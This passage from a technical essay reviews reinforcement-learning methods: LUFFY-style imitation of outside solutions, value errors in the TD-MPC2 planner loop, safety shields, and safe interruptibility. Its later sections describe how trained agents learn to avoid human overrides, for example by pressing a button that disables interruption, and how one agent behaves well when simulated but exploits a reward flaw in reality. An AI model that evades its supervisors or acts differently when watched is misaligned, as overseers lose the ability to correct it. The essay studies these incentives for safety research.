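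Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY only once per model and did not test whether it helps a model that has already had proper SFT. Zhong and colleagues got 48.4 when they reran LUFFY, which is closer to the original result, but their comparison still lists the uncorrected 48.2 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that mixing beats the two-stage method. A model that solves nothing can learn from outside solutions, but copying them before reinforcement learning seems to work better than mixing them into it.

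### Exploration and entropy

Yan and colleagues also tested LUFFY's components separately. Plain mixed-policy GRPO scored 44.4, slightly below on-policy training. Shaping raised this to 47.8, and removing PPO's clip from the model's own rollouts raised it to 50.1. Each change lowered the on-policy score, to 42.0 with shaping and 44.9 without the clip.

The LUFFY paper explains the results through entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over next tokens. Under on-policy training, entropy fell almost to zero after about 200 steps, so the model's rollouts became nearly identical. Under plain mixing it fell even faster, because a weight of π mainly reinforces outside tokens that the model already favours. With shaping, entropy stayed higher throughout training than it did under on-policy training.

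Some of this extra variety is useful. In *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) gave models 32 attempts at each problem. Models trained on-policy solved as many problems as the untrained model or fewer, while models trained with LUFFY solved more.

High entropy can also be a sign of instability. Zhong and colleagues found that LUFFY became unstable late in training, and they attribute this to the missing clip. When they took four gradient steps on each batch of rollouts, entropy exploded and LUFFY collapsed midway through training, while their own method, which keeps a clip, stayed stable. LUFFY also collapsed on a 14-billion-parameter model.

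### Separate baselines for outside samples

The model's own rollouts and the outside samples do not have to share an average. In MENTOR, the method of Jiang and colleagues, the model's own rollouts are compared only with each other. A guided rollout has the advantage

α × max(0, reward − average reward of the model's own rollouts),

with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The factor α shrinks during training, and guided failures have no effect. If the model's own rollouts all fail and a guided one succeeds, the failures have an advantage of 0 and the guided success has α. This removes the noise that the outside solution adds to the failures in LUFFY. The push to imitate the guided answers remains.

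MENTOR also samples differently, mixing the two models' next-token probabilities while writing an answer and giving the stronger model more influence where the current policy is uncertain. The two models must share a vocabulary, so the mixture's true probabilities are available. But as written, the objective divides by the old policy's probabilities instead, so it doesn't correct for the stronger model's influence on sampling.

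On nine benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.8 with on-policy training, 42.8 with LUFFY and 46.7 with MENTOR. Llama 3.1 averaged 20.6, 21.5 and 23.8, in the same order. MENTOR changes both the sampling and the baseline, so these results don't isolate the effect of the separate baseline.

Other methods keep more of LUFFY's design. *E3-TIR* (2026) applies LUFFY's shaping to tool-using agents, but computes a separate advantage for the agent's own attempts. Some of its rollouts continue from the opening of an expert's solution. When one of these rollouts fails, the method blocks the gradient on the opening so that training doesn't penalize good expert steps. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) uses a shared average but adds the outside solution only if every rollout fails. This limits imitation to the hardest tasks, although those groups have the same lopsided advantages as in LUFFY.

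Another limitation of a shared average is that answers with equal rewards get equal advantages, however much they differ in other ways. *One Offset, Two Directions* (2026) examines this problem in groups whose rollouts follow different strategies, and proposes shifting the baseline for each subgroup. In principle, developers could use such a shift to favour the model's own successes over copied ones.

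### When guidance is worth its bias

In October 2026, Torres, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *When Does External Guidance Help LLM Reasoning?*, treated outside guidance as a trade-off between bias and noise. They combine two gradients, one from the model's own rollouts with weight 1 − λ and one from guided rollouts with weight λ. Let σ² be the variance of the first gradient, R the largest reward, T the number of tokens, and δ the largest total variation distance between guided and unguided answers. They bound the bias by λRδ√T. With B = R²δ²T, their bound on the expected squared error is

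λ²B + (1 − λ)²σ² + λ²(σ² + B).

The first term is the squared bias, and the other two are the noise in the two gradients. Torres and colleagues give the best weight as σ²/(σ² + B), but minimizing their bound gives half that. When δ = 0, both sources are equally good, so the best weight should be ½, but their formula gives 1.

With equal weights, the bound is (σ² + B)/2. This is lower than σ², the error without guidance, only if B is less than σ². The bias from equal weighting is therefore worth accepting when the model's own gradient is noisy, the answers are short, and the guided answers resemble what the model would write itself.

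LUFFY's outside solutions are far from meeting the last condition. The current policy would almost never write them, so δ is close to 1. If R and σ are also 1 and the solution has 1,000 tokens, the best weight is about 0.05%. If the model never solves the problem, its own gradient is always 0 and has no noise, so the best weight by this criterion is 0, even though this is the case in which developers want guidance.

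This happens because the analysis measures error against the gradient of expected reward, which is practically zero for a model that solves nothing. An outside solution can help such a model by moving it to a point where its own rollouts begin to succeed, but the error of a single step does not capture that benefit.

The theory also predicts that guidance should fade during training, although the argument uses T for both training steps and answer length. LUFFY already reduces its guidance as the model succeeds, and MENTOR does so on a schedule. The paper's experiments are weak evidence. For example, it compares the compute each method needed to reach 50% on a competition mathematics test, but the highest score it lists on that test is 36.7%.

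### Habits that the verifier does not check

LUFFY's verifier checks only the final answer, but a positive advantage reinforces every token of the outside solution. Suppose a model asks permission before a risky step half the time, the outside solution takes the step without asking, and the model's own rollouts all fail for unrelated reasons. The shaped update raises the logit for not asking by 0.875 × 0.069 = 0.06. The model's own rollouts don't offset this increase on average, because asking doesn't affect their reward.

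Shaping increases the risk that the model will copy bad habits it does not yet have. If the model skips the request only 1% of the time, shaping makes the update about eight times larger than a weight of π would. The formula treats an unfamiliar bad habit the same way as an unfamiliar reasoning step. Imitation fades once the model begins to succeed, but nothing then reverses a copied habit that the reward does not measure.

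Filtering the outside solutions for correctness does not help with this. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), which trains models that reason about images, keeps an outside solution only if its final answer is right, so a solution that reaches the right answer through an unsafe step would pass.

There is good evidence that models trained with LUFFY copy DeepSeek-R1's wording as well as its mathematics. Yan and colleagues used 1,000 held-out problems to score how closely each model's wording matched DeepSeek-R1's, from 0 to 100. The model trained on-policy scored 8.8, the LUFFY model 44.8 and the SFT model 57.5. Jiang and colleagues found that LUFFY made models use "okay" and "wait" excessively, while models trained with MENTOR mainly picked up words that were more useful, such as "verify" and "check".

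Training can also damage abilities that the reward does not measure. Zhong and colleagues used LUFFY to train a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, which then averaged 41.5 in mathematics but scored only 2.7% on a multiple-choice test of school science, where guessing would give about 25%. The model scored 60.7% on a broader multiple-choice test, so the low science score was probably due to answers in the wrong format rather than a loss of scientific knowledge.

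Yan, Limozin, Jiang, Zhong, Torres and their colleagues report no tests of refusals, permission-seeking or harmful acts. They measured accuracy, and some also measured entropy, answer length or wording. None of them checked whether the trained model picks up the stronger model's safety habits, or any of its traits that are not visible in the text.

Two related projects did measure safety. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares two ways to teach safe behaviour with the same prompts. Training on the model's current rollouts scored 4 points higher on safety than imitating answers the model had generated beforehand. The two methods also used different losses, so the source of the samples may explain only part of the gap. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms during reinforcement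 learning on safety tasks, then fell by 4.4% in a later stage. Neither project used LUFFY, but counting refusals before and after LUFFY training would show whether outside solutions change a model's safety behaviour.

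## A planner collects the data and a policy learns from it: TD-MPC2 and its repairs

With LUFFY, the model still writes most of its training answers. In some robot-control systems, a planner chooses all the recorded actions, and the policy learns from the results.

Most research on this arrangement builds on TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang released in 2023. TD-MPC2 learns a world model, which predicts the next state and the reward for any action. It also learns a value function Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward after action a in state s, with each later step discounted by a factor γ of 0.99. Finally, it learns a fast policy that proposes an action without any search. At every step, the system plans as follows:

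1. The planner draws 512 sequences of three actions. The policy proposes 24 of them and the rest are random.
2. The world model predicts the rewards of each sequence. Its score is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(s₃, a₃), where a₃ is the action the policy would choose at the end.
3. The planner shifts its sampling towards the 64 best sequences and repeats the search several times.
4. The robot executes only the first action of the result, and the planner starts again from the new state.

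The system stores each step in a replay buffer that holds up to a million steps. The policy then learns to choose the action with the highest Q-value.

### How an overestimate survives

For a stored step with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the current policy would choose at s′. The planner's choice of a needs no importance weight, because Q(s, a) is already conditional on a. The problem is a′, which the planner may never have taken at s′.

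Suppose a robot at s′ can take a normal step, with a true value of 10, or lunge forward, with a true value of 2. The value function estimates the step correctly but values the lunge at 15, so the policy chooses to lunge. The planner simulates the lunge, predicts a fall and takes the normal step instead. If the reward for reaching s′ was 1, the target for the previous state is 1 + 0.99 × 15 = 15.85. This is too high whether the robot follows the planner, for which the correct target is 10.9, or the policy, for which it is 2.98. With the same reward one state further back, the target rises to 16.7.

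If the robot followed the learned policy, it would lunge, fall and record the low reward, which would lower the estimate of 15. The planner correctly avoids the lunge, so this correction never happens. Importance weights cannot make the correction either, because the buffer contains no lunge from s′ (a failure of support).

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of these errors by comparing TD-MPC2's value estimates at the start of an episode with the average return over 100 episodes in which the policy acted without the planner.

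| Task | Action dimensions | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, "slide" | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

An error of 2,159% means that the estimate was almost 23 times the true value. Percentages somewhat exaggerate the problem when the policy alone earns very little, but the estimates on the hard tasks also failed to converge towards the true values during training. This happened even though TD-MPC2 already guards against overestimation in a standard way, by using the lower of two value networks' estimates in the target.

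*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found the same split in performance. On a simple walking robot, TD-MPC2's policy performed about as well as its planner. On the dog and humanoid running tasks, the planner did well but the policy did poorly, and the planner's estimated improvement over the policy's proposals kept growing during training.

Lin and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, in which value errors widen the gap between planner and policy, and the wider gap then keeps those errors from being corrected. Their theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap. With γ = 0.99 and three-step plans, that limit allows 66-fold growth in one round of training. Almost any result would be consistent with it, so the measurements are much better evidence than the theorem.

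The planner also prevents some errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) examined a version of TD-MPC2 trained without planning and found that it greatly underestimated the value of a stronger policy's actions, probably because its training data contained nothing similar. The planner's random sampling adds such actions to the data, so removing the planner from data collection would replace one kind of value error with another.

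### Keeping the policy near the recorded actions

The remedy of Lin and colleagues, also called TD-M(PC)², changes fewer than ten lines of TD-MPC2's code. The planner's search ends in a probability distribution μ over actions, which the system stores with each step. The policy then maximizes the average, over its own actions, of

Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s).

The first term favours actions with a high estimated value, and the second favours variety. The third penalizes actions that the planner was unlikely to take. With β = 1, if μ makes the lunge 3,000 times less likely than the normal step, the third term lowers the lunge's score by 8 relative to the step. The lunge then scores 3 points below the step instead of 5 above it (ignoring the small variety term and the method's rescaling of Q). The target therefore uses the normal step and falls to 10.9.

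Lin and colleagues tested the method on 21 simulated tasks, training for two million steps on each. Fourteen came from HumanoidBench, where a humanoid with hands must walk, climb stairs or keep its balance, and seven involved a dog or a simpler humanoid. On HumanoidBench, the method's average final return was more than double TD-MPC2's. On the other seven tasks the average improved only slightly, with clear gains on three dog tasks and none on the humanoid. Overestimation fell sharply on all four tasks in the table.

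Pure imitation of the planner, without the value term, did nearly as well as the full method on dog trotting and humanoid running. On these two tasks at least, most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding actions the planner would not take, and little from training the policy to maximize value.

The drawback of the penalty is that it keeps the current policy close to outdated actions. A buffer of a million steps includes actions that much worse planners chose early in training. Lin and colleagues partly avoid this by leaving the penalty off until the value estimates pass a threshold, which took about 100,000 steps on one humanoid task.

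### Copying the planner, as AlphaZero did

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, trained its policy network to match the moves its search selected. The improved network then guided the next search. AlphaZero also trained its value network on the results of games in which the search chose the moves, so the value estimates were for play with search.

Wang and colleagues applied the first half of this design to robot control with BMPC. Its policy learns to imitate the planner's stored distributions instead of maximising Q, which removes the incentive to choose the lunge. On the dog and humanoid tasks, BMPC reached 90% of the final reward in an average of 90,000 steps, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. Its policy alone performed nearly as well as its planner.

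Unlike AlphaZero, BMPC learns the value of its policy rather than its planner. Its target is the world model's predicted reward for the policy's action, plus the discounted value of the predicted next state. This estimates the future reward if the robot followed the policy from then on, but the robot actually keeps planning. Suppose the policy imitates the planner imperfectly and lunges 10% of the time. Its value at s′ is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 (if it makes no later mistakes), although the planner would earn 10. The planner may therefore reject a route that it could handle but the policy could not.

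The right value to use depends on whether the planner or the policy will control the robot. The policy's value is too pessimistic for a robot that always plans. If the robot will run on the policy alone, the planner's value would be dangerously optimistic, because it would rate a narrow ledge as safe even though the policy sometimes lunges.

Wang and colleagues found in an experiment that the value function matters more than the policy's proposals. When TD-MPC2's planner received proposals from an imitating policy but the value function stayed tied to the old policy, performance did not improve. It improved only when they also learned the imitating policy's value.

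### Replanning old data

Imitation makes the planner's old stored distributions more harmful, since the policy now learns from little else. BMPC therefore runs the current planner on 20 stored states after every ten updates and replaces their distributions. It replans 0.8% of the samples used in training, while earlier methods replanned 99% or more. Performance was considerably worse with less frequent replanning, but more frequent replanning brought little further gain.

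*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) points out that refreshing replaces an action whose real outcome is in the buffer with one the robot never executes. If the new plan exploits an error in the world model, the policy learns to imitate the mistake, and the buffer contains no outcome that contradicts it.

As a compromise, Evers and colleagues subtract a penalty when replanning, proportional to the disagreement among several copies of the world model and value function. The refreshed plans favour actions on which the copies agree. In tests on eight tasks, the penalty helped only where an episode could end early, for instance because the robot fell, so they restrict it to such tasks. With the penalty and other changes to the planner, their system matched BMPC's final performance in 57% fewer steps.

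### An adjustable pull and a wider repair

*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) treats TD-MPC2 and BMPC as two ends of a scale. Its method, PO-MPC, trains the policy to maximize value minus λ times the KL divergence from the planner. Setting λ to 0 gives TD-MPC2's policy update, and a very large λ gives pure imitation. The table shows average returns after one million steps, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results.

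| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 dog and humanoid tasks | 886 | 936 | 940 | 939 | 938 |
| 13 HumanoidBench tasks | 255 | 590 | 532 | 723 | 744 |

Intermediate values of λ did best on HumanoidBench, although the 95% intervals of BMPC and PO-MPC overlap widely. On one balancing task, the return rose from 87 with BMPC to 690 with λ = 9. The drawbacks are another setting to tune and an additional value function that includes the divergence penalty.

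PO-MPC can also train an intermediate network, the adaptive prior, to summarize the stored plans, and keep the policy close to that network. Serra-Gomez and colleagues prove that this reduces noise in the policy's gradient without changing its average. The average gradient therefore still points towards the same mixture of past planners, so the prior does not remove the bias from old plans. PO-MPC relies on BMPC's replanning to remove that bias.

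Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, argue that bringing the policy closer to the planner repairs only part of the loop. Their method, PL-MPC, starts from TD-M(PC)² and makes three changes:

- The value target includes up to three recorded rewards before it relies on an estimate.
- The planner lowers the value at the end of a plan when its value networks disagree.
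- The policy imitates actions from high-scoring episodes more strongly.

The first change brings in more real experience but makes the value harder to interpret. The recorded rewards come from an old planner's actions, while the value estimate added to them assumes the current policy. The target is therefore an estimate of the return for an agent that follows the old planner for a few steps and then switches to the current policy.

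PL-MPC scored higher than TD-M(PC)² on eight of 13 HumanoidBench tasks and lower on five. Its return was higher on the hardest balancing task (387 against 98) and on hurdles (466 against 199), but lower on running (658 against 852). Averaged over all 13 tasks, its return was only slightly higher, at 702 against 674. Starting the weighted imitation later recovered most of the loss on one sitting task but reduced the gain on hurdles. In a trial with a real robot arm, PL-MPC fitted a wrench onto a nut in 23 of 31 attempts and TD-M(PC)² in 19. The trial used only one trained policy per method, so that difference could easily be chance.

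Neither paper compares PO-MPC with PL-MPC, and it is unclear from their published scores which is better, because the two papers report very different scores for the same method, BMPC. On humanoid running, BMPC scored 828 in the tests by Serra-Gomez and colleagues but only 358 in the tests by Boyalakuntla and colleagues, who trained it for three times as long.

### Deploying the policy without the planner's constraint

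Wang and colleagues suggest running BMPC's policy without the planner when a robot needs fast reactions. Suppose the planner had enforced a safety rule during training, such as rejecting every plan that brings the robot within 20 centimetres of a staircase. The buffer would then contain no data from inside that zone and no falls down the stairs. The absence of falls would be evidence about the safety of the planner with its rule, but almost no evidence about how safe the policy is on its own.

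No experiment on TD-MPC2 or its repairs removed such a rule, so we can only infer how they would behave without it. TD-MPC2's policy looks most dangerous, because it is trained to maximise estimated value and no experience would correct an overestimate near the stairs. An imitating policy should usually stay away from the stairs, but it has no examples of how to recover if it drifts too close. Even if its chance of entering the zone were only 1 in 1,000 at each step, about 63% of 1,000-step episodes would include an entry. Penalties for disagreement between value networks help only if the networks disagree about the zone, and they could all make the same mistake because they learned from the same data.

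The closest direct evidence comes from a two-player version of the game Snake. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shield that looks several moves ahead and blocks actions with too high a risk of collision. The researchers trained agents with and without the shield, then had each agent play 1,000 games under both conditions. In two of the training runs, the agent also lost 100 points for every blocked action. The table shows the number of wins for agents whose reward encouraged risk-taking.

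| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield and penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield and penalty | 741 | 925 |

All four agents did about equally well with the shield on. With it off, the agent that had trained without it won most often and collided least. The penalties reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. This is good evidence that training with a constraint can leave a policy less safe when the constraint is removed, although these agents learned from their own filtered actions rather than by imitating a planner.

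The result depends on how the constraint is removed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents continued to learn while the researchers gradually switched the shield off. These agents committed some violations, but far fewer than agents that had never had a shield, probably because gradual removal lets an agent experience the states it had avoided while it still has some protection.

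A policy can also appear safe only because the test resembles its training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), a policy learned to balance a pole on a cart in episodes of 200 steps. Without a shield, it was perfectly safe over 200 steps but almost never over 1,000. With the shield, it remained safe throughout. Developers who test a policy without its planner should therefore use longer episodes and different starting points from those in training.

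The simplest solution is to keep the constraint at deployment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a suitable filter can reach the best performance that the safety rule allows, but the proof covers the policy and filter together. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, and calls this critical because the policy learns to work with the filter. If the full planner is too slow, a smaller filter that checks only the safety rule may be fast enough. If not, developers need data from the avoided states, for instance from a simulator.

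## Human overrides during training

When a robot or software agent learns in the real world, a human supervisor often stops it or takes over the controls, doing the job that the automatic staircase rule does in the planner example. The supervisor's actions then enter the training data, and the rewards that follow them can teach the agent to avoid the supervisor.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how to train an agent that neither seeks nor avoids human interruptions. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down and carries it in, so the trip earns 0. If we count each trip as one job, going outside is worth 0.5 on average, so a robot that maximizes its reward stays inside. The humans meant only to keep the robot dry, but their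 interruptions taught it to neglect the more important job.

Avoidance can take less obvious forms, such as making a person afraid to intervene. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often brakes, which slows both cars, but doesn't dare to when the rear car is close behind, even though the brakes still work. The rear car therefore earns more reward by tailgating, despite a small penalty for it.

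Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it still learns the policy that would be best if it were never interrupted again. They assume that the reward function is correct. They begin by treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than as an event in its environment.

### Chosen and executed actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalized this idea. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probability of each next state after an action. The paper's modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without overrides, this equals π(a | s). If the warehouse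 robot chooses to go outside half the time and the supervisor stops half of those trips, P_A for going outside is 25%.

P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who simulates the agent before deciding whether to let it act. It also covers worn-out motors and quantization errors, which make the executed action differ from the chosen one.

An agent can avoid overrides by changing its situation, for example by hiding or by disabling its off switch. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to do this an adversarial state incentive. An agent can also change its policy so that the policy no longer triggers the override, for example by behaving well whenever someone simulates it. They call the incentive to do this an adversarial policy incentive. Whether a trained agent has either incentive depends on what its learning algorithm optimizes.

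### What three objectives make of an override

The most direct objective is total reward. Evolution strategies, for instance, try many slightly different policies and move towards those that score well. These scores include the effects of overrides, so the best policy is the one that earns the most reward when overrides can happen, and both kinds of avoidance can increase that reward.

Q-learning instead uses the Bellman optimality equation, which defines the value of an action through the best action available afterwards:

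Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. P_A doesn't appear in this equation. The maximum assumes that the agent will get to take the best next action, even if a supervisor would block it. The solution is therefore the best policy for a world without overrides, and it contains no reason to avoid them.

The policy-value objective replaces the maximum with an action from the policy that the agent is following:

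Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)].

Sarsa updates the value of an action using the value of the next action, a′. When a human can override the agent, a′ can mean either the action the policy chooses or the action that is executed. Virtual Sarsa draws a′ from the policy, whether or not the agent would have been able to execute it, and has the same solution as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa takes a′ from the log of executed actions, so its values include the effect of future overrides.

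In the warehouse, suppose that a robot that has gone outside can carry a box for 1 or stand still for 0, and that the supervisor forces it to stand still half the time. If we ignore discounting, the objectives give these results:

| Objective | Value of going outside | Value of sorting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality (Q-learning) | 1 | 0.6 | Go outside |
| Policy value, next action from the policy (virtual Sarsa) | 1 | 0.6 | Go outside |
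| Policy value, next action from the log (empirical Sarsa) | 0.5 | 0.6 | Stay inside |
| Total reward (evolution strategies) | 0.5 | 0.6 | Stay inside |

Empirical Sarsa still does not account for an override of the current action, because Q(s, a) is conditioned on a being taken. The agent has an incentive to avoid states where the supervisor intervenes, but no incentive to disguise its policy.

### When learning converges

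Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge with probability 1 to the values of the world without overrides. The proof applies to algorithms that store a separate value for each state and action, and it requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa's policy must also come to choose the highest-valued action. Empirical Sarsa converges under the same conditions if its equations have a solution, but sometimes they have none. In one counterexample, a supervisor intervenes only if the policy chooses a certain action with probability 1. That action has the highest value when its probability is below 1, but a lower value than an alternative when its probability is 1, so no policy is stable.

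The requirement to execute every action is a form of the support condition, and it conflicts with the purpose of an override. If the supervisor always blocks an action, the agent never learns what the action would have earned. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let a stop command fail at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. One of their schedules sets the failure probability at c/log t after t steps, so with c = 1, a stop command would still fail 7% of the time after a million steps. This rate is too high for an override that keeps a robot away from people, though it is acceptable for one that keeps the robot dry.

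"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that an idealized agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment can be made safely interruptible in a weaker, long-run average sense. So great learning ability doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption. But the proof covers only one specially designed agent, and it doesn't show that agents trained to maximize total reward would be safely interruptible.

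### The experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small game. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the option it didn't choose. It can complete the task as intended, for a reward of 0 in simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward function, for 1 in simulation or 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

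All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the game.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

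The honest policy would have earned a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality, where the supervisor no longer intervened. The supervisor repeatedly caught Q-learning and virtual Sarsa trying to exploit the flaw. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two may be preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious.

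The other two tests came from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one, the agent's route to a goal passes through a cell where a supervisor stops it half the time, but it can take a detour to a button that disables the interruption. Evolution strategies and empirical Sarsa learned to press the button, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not. In the other test, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which 90% of its actions are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they ignored the random actions that would follow, as they had ignored the interruptions, while evolution strategies and empirical Sarsa avoided it.

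Neither group of algorithms handled both cases well, because each treats all modifications of its actions alike. Developers can make the distinction themselves by choosing which action to log. They could log the executed action for supervisor overrides, so that Q-learning ignores the override, and the chosen action for the effects of whisky, so that Q-learning takes those effects into account as part of the environment. This works only if the modification depends on the policy's choice in the current state, so it would not work for a supervisor who simulates the agent's behaviour in other states.

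### Off-policy learning is not the same as indifference

Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference between the algorithms to whether they learn off-policy or on-policy. They expected Q-learning to be indifferent to overrides because it is off-policy. They regarded Sarsa and policy gradients as unsafe because both are on-policy, although a simple change could sometimes fix them.

Langlois and Everitt show that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict how it responds to overrides. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores overrides, just as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they respond to overrides in different ways. The response depends on the objective that the algorithm satisfies in the limit. Before anyone proposed the on-policy/off-policy rule, Orseau and Armstrong had already described a counterexample, a safe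 version of Sarsa that works like virtual Sarsa.

A small change to an off-policy algorithm can also remove its indifference. Leike and colleagues used a form of Q-learning whose targets can include several recorded rewards. They limited the targets to one reward because, with three, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The extra rewards came from executed actions, so they included the effects of the modification. A developer who lengthened the targets to speed up learning could likewise give an agent a reason to avoid its supervisor.

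Indifference can also fail when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents that observe only their own actions can learn from overrides of other agents, even if each agent's algorithm is safely interruptible. They propose removing interrupted experiences from the data, provided the agents can detect interruptions. They prove that the remaining experiences have the same transition probabilities as they would without interruptions. This proof is needed because Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

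### Three ways to update a policy gradient

Orseau and Armstrong left open the question of methods that search directly for a policy. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, in a small additional experiment. It behaved unlike the other four algorithms, and they left the explanation to future work. For simple overrides, however, the answer follows clearly from the policy-gradient formula.

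Suppose the warehouse robot chooses in a single step to go outside (50%), sort boxes (40%) or stand still (10%). The supervisor replaces half of the trips outside with standing still, so the robot actually goes outside 25% of the time, sorts boxes 40% and stands still 35%. The reward depends on the executed action and is 1 for going outside, 0.6 for sorting boxes and 0 for standing still. The table shows the average gradient on each action's logit under three training rules.

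| Training rule | Go outside | Sort boxes | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the chosen action with the reward that followed | +0.005 | +0.044 | −0.049 |
| Raise the probability of every executed action | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Credit the executed action, with an importance weight | +0.13 | −0.056 | −0.074 |

The first rule gives the exact gradient of the expected reward with overrides present. Choosing to go outside earns only 0.5 on average, so training increasingly favours sorting, and the robot ends up avoiding the supervisor.

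The second rule imitates the combined behaviour of robot and supervisor. Developers apply something close to this rule when they give a positive advantage to every executed action in an episode where a human took over and the task then succeeded. As with the quantized sampler, the policy keeps shifting after the first correction. The supervisor continues to block half of the remaining trips, so training lowers the rate of going outside until it approaches zero.

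In the third rule, the behaviour policy is the robot and supervisor combined, so the importance weight is 0.5/0.25 = 2 for going outside, 1 for sorting and 0.1/0.35 = 0.29 for standing still. This gives the exact gradient for a world without overrides, but developers usually have to estimate the probabilities when the supervisor is human.

If the supervisor blocks every trip, the third rule has nothing to reweight, so the gradient is the same as if going outside earned exactly the baseline. The gradient for going outside is −0.12 with no baseline and +0.03 with a baseline of 0.6. The developers' choice of baseline therefore determines whether the robot learns to favour the blocked action, regardless of what that action would have earned.

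Longer tasks also need a weight for every step. Suppose a trip takes ten steps and the supervisor has a 50% chance of stopping the robot at each one. On average, only one trip in 1,024 finishes without being stopped, and that trip has a weight of 1,024. If developers truncate this weight, the robot again learns mostly from a world with overrides.

The first rule is exact only if the supervisor reacts to the current state and the chosen action. If the supervisor simulates the policy elsewhere, the true gradient has an extra term for how the policy's simulated behaviour affects the chance of an override. Crediting chosen actions omits this term, so it doesn't directly teach an agent to behave well only when simulated. Evolution strategies include the effect automatically because they compare the total rewards of whole policies.

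### Leaving overridden steps out of the gradient

Many automatic safety controllers always give the same action in the same state. When actions are continuous, such a controller has no probability density to divide by, so importance weights are undefined, as Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeExplorer*. They study walking robots with a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a designated safe region, and they mask the overridden steps. The controller's actions don't depend on the policy's parameters, so they contribute nothing to the gradient, and training can use the log-probabilities of only the steps where the policy was in control.

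The masked gradient is the exact gradient of the expected reward with overrides present, so masking does not make the agent indifferent to them. The mask removes overridden steps from the gradient, but rewards during and after an override still count towards the advantage of earlier steps. In the two-step warehouse example, the robot decides to go outside before the override, so that decision still earns 0.5 on average and the robot still learns to stay inside.

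This incentive is useful for walking robots because the developers want the robot to avoid states where it might fall. When a human supervises the agent, the same incentive could lead it to places where the supervisor can't intervene.

The result also requires the controller to take over in a fixed set of states. A human who blocks particular actions when the robot is about to take them doesn't meet this condition. If developers mask the blocked trips in the one-step example, only the trips that earned 1 remain, so going outside looks better than it is with overrides present. GLM-5's crash filter has the same selection effect.

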